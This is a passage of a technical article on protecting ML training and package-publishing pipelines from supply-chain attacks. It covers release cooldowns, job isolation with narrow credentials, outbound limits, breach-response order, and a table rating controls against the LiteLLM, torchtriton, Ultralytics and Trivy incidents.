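The evidence on this is mixed. Security companies discovered the malicious Telnyx and agent-framework releases. But the March LiteLLM attack is a poor example for Woodruff, because users' reports and the crash at FutureSearch helped expose it. Universal cooldowns would probably have delayed its discovery, though scanners might well have found it within three days.

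Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which PyPI itself holds each release for a few days before anyone can install it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release in the meantime. The project's maintainers would get a notice, which would alert them to an upload made with a stolen token. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, including anyone who runs a single `pip install` outside a configured project. Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before they move to its testing version.

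Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better but doubted that developers would give up instant publication. PyPI would also need an exception for urgent fixes, which an attacker with a stolen token could try to use. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April, so a cooldown remains the practical choice for most users.

### Disposable runners and outbound limits

A disposable runner limits how long a malicious release can keep running. The organisation deletes the machine after each job, along with any background service or startup hook that the malware installed. This does not recover secrets that were already stolen. Because each clean machine installs the newest permitted release, disposable runners work best with a lock file.

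A firewall that lets the job contact only the services it needs, such as the internal mirror and a storage bucket, can stop secrets from leaving. This would have stopped the agent-framework stealer from sending its data to a public request-inspection service. It also blocks malware that downloads its most harmful part later, as the packages Island reported did.

A firewall allowlist gives weaker protection if it includes a service that anyone can use. If a training job is allowed to contact Hugging Face, for example, malware in that job could upload stolen data to an attacker's account there. The firewall also has to cover DNS lookups, since a program can hide small amounts of data in them. Keeping the allowlist up to date takes work because training scripts tend to download models and datasets from unexpected places.

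### Dividing up a training job

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run LiteLLM's unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments. A compromised scanner would then not have access to the publishing token. The same isolation works for training jobs.

Suppose the fine-tuning job from the opening example also reads a private dataset from cloud storage and reports to an experiment tracker. The job originally installs the newest version of each package when it starts, and it holds three long-lived credentials: a hub token that can change everything the developer can, a storage key and a tracker key. Credential-stealing malware in any of those packages can take all three.

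The developer could divide it into four jobs.

| Job | Packages | Credentials | Permitted connections | What a stealer could still take or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the image | all training packages, from a lock file | none | internal mirror | could alter the image |
| Fetch the data and base model | storage and hub clients | short-lived read access to one dataset and one model | storage and hub | the data, and the read access until it expires |
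| Train | those in the image | none | none | could alter the model or spoil the run |
| Upload | hub and tracker clients | short-lived write access to one model; a tracker key | hub and tracker | the tracker key, and the write access until it expires |

The fetch job puts the dataset and the base model on a disk. The launcher attaches that disk to the training machine as read-only, along with a second disk for the results, so the training script needs no keys. The script writes its progress to a file, which the upload job later sends to the tracker. A separate trusted job stores the image in the registry, so the build job does not need write access to it.

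The training machine must have no cloud role attached. Otherwise, malware could request new credentials from the metadata service even after the environment variables are removed. On Kubernetes, the container also needs to have either no service account token or one without useful permissions.

The upload job should copy the model files without loading them, because loading a pickle file can run code. If the job runs in CI, it can get its write access through workload identity. If the job needs approval, someone other than the person who started it should approve it. This reduces the danger from one stolen account, although the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October had tokens from two engineers.

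The job that runs the most packages now has the fewest credentials. A stealer in that job can read the dataset, the code and the model but cannot send them anywhere directly. In principle, it could hide some data in the model files, which the upload job then publishes. It can also still put a backdoor in the weights, which neither this arrangement nor a signature from the upload job would reveal.

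The arrangement requires extra storage and time to copy the data, and the developer can't watch the training run live. A job spread over several machines must also let those machines contact each other. On a service such as Hugging Face Jobs, which deletes a job's files when it ends, the training job has to save the model elsewhere before it finishes. A fine-grained token for one private repository would be enough for this, and a second job could then publish the model. Someone who stole the token could change the private copy but none of the developer's other models.

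Many teams will find four jobs too much trouble for a small experiment. The easiest improvement is to replace the broad write token with a fine-grained token for one model, which takes a few minutes and protects everything else on the account.

### Responding to a breach

The order of the response matters, because malware that is still running can copy the replacement secrets.

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from the network and stop its jobs, but keep a copy of the disk for investigators. Avoid running Python on it, since this may trigger a startup hook.
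2. **Find every affected machine.** Search lock files, container images and installer caches for the malicious version, as well as the environments of editor plugins and other tools.
3. **Replace the machines and images.** Uninstalling the package leaves background services behind. On Kubernetes, check the other machines in the cluster too.
4. **Revoke the old credentials, then issue new ones.** Do this from a clean computer, and cover everything the malicious code could reach.
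5. **Review the logs.** Look for new cloud users, changed permissions, unfamiliar package releases and unexpected changes to models on the hub.
6. **Check what the team has published.** Compare packages and models with copies stored before the breach, somewhere the stolen credentials could not reach.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attacker has an administrator's GitHub token. The team creates a new publishing token at 10:00 and saves it as a GitHub secret, then revokes the administrator's token at noon. During those two hours, the attacker could run a workflow that copies the new publishing token. Revoking the administrator's token first closes this gap, but releases stop until the team issues a new publishing token.

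Aqua and LiteLLM suffered further attacks through credentials they had failed to revoke. A team should therefore test each credential after revoking it, to confirm that it no longer works.

The log review has to cover the period from when the malicious package first ran, not when somebody noticed it, until the last stolen credential expired. In the earlier example, the training job's credentials lasted six hours, so the review has to include the six hours after the machine shut down.

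LiteLLM's response in March included most of these steps. The company replaced the affected keys and related ones, paused releases and checked its last 20 versions for tampering, and an outside security firm repeated the check. Checking a model for tampering is harder than checking a package. If a stealer ran inside the training job, it is safest to retrain the model on a clean machine, though for a large model this may cost more than the risk justifies.

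### Controls against the main incidents

The table covers a training or build machine that would otherwise have installed or run the malicious software. It assumes the team made its lock file before the attack and had not updated it since. For the packages Island reported, it assumes a developer deliberately added one to a project. "The 2026 hijacks" are the malicious releases of LiteLLM (March and October), Lightning and agent-framework.

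| Control | `torchtriton`, 2022 | Ultralytics 8.3.41, 2024 | Trivy's moved tags, 2026 | The 2026 hijacks | The packages Island reported, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Stopped: different file | Stopped: new version | No effect: not a Python package | Stopped: new versions | No effect: the lock file would include the malware |
| One index per package | Stopped: pip would have ignored PyPI's copy | No effect: right index | No effect: no package index involved | No effect: right index | No effect: right index |
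| Three-day cooldown | Limited: it was available for about five days | Stopped: a clean version followed within days | No effect: workflows already used the tags | Stopped for LiteLLM and agent-framework, probably for Lightning | Limited: only delays the first installation |
| GitHub Actions pinned by commit | No effect: came through pip | No effect: came through pip | Stopped: the commit could not change | No effect: came through pip | No effect: came through pip |
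| Outbound limits | Limited: blocks the attacker's server, if they cover name lookups | Limited: can cut off the miner | Limited: may block the theft | Limited: may block the theft | Limited: may block the later download |
| Disposable runner | No effect: the theft was immediate | Limited: mining ends with the job | No effect: the theft was immediate | Limited: removes what the malware installed | Limited: removes the startup hook |
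| Narrow credentials and separate jobs | Limited: fewer keys to steal | No effect: the miner needed no keys | Limited: the scan would have no publishing token | Limited: fewer keys, shorter access | Limited: fewer keys, shorter access |
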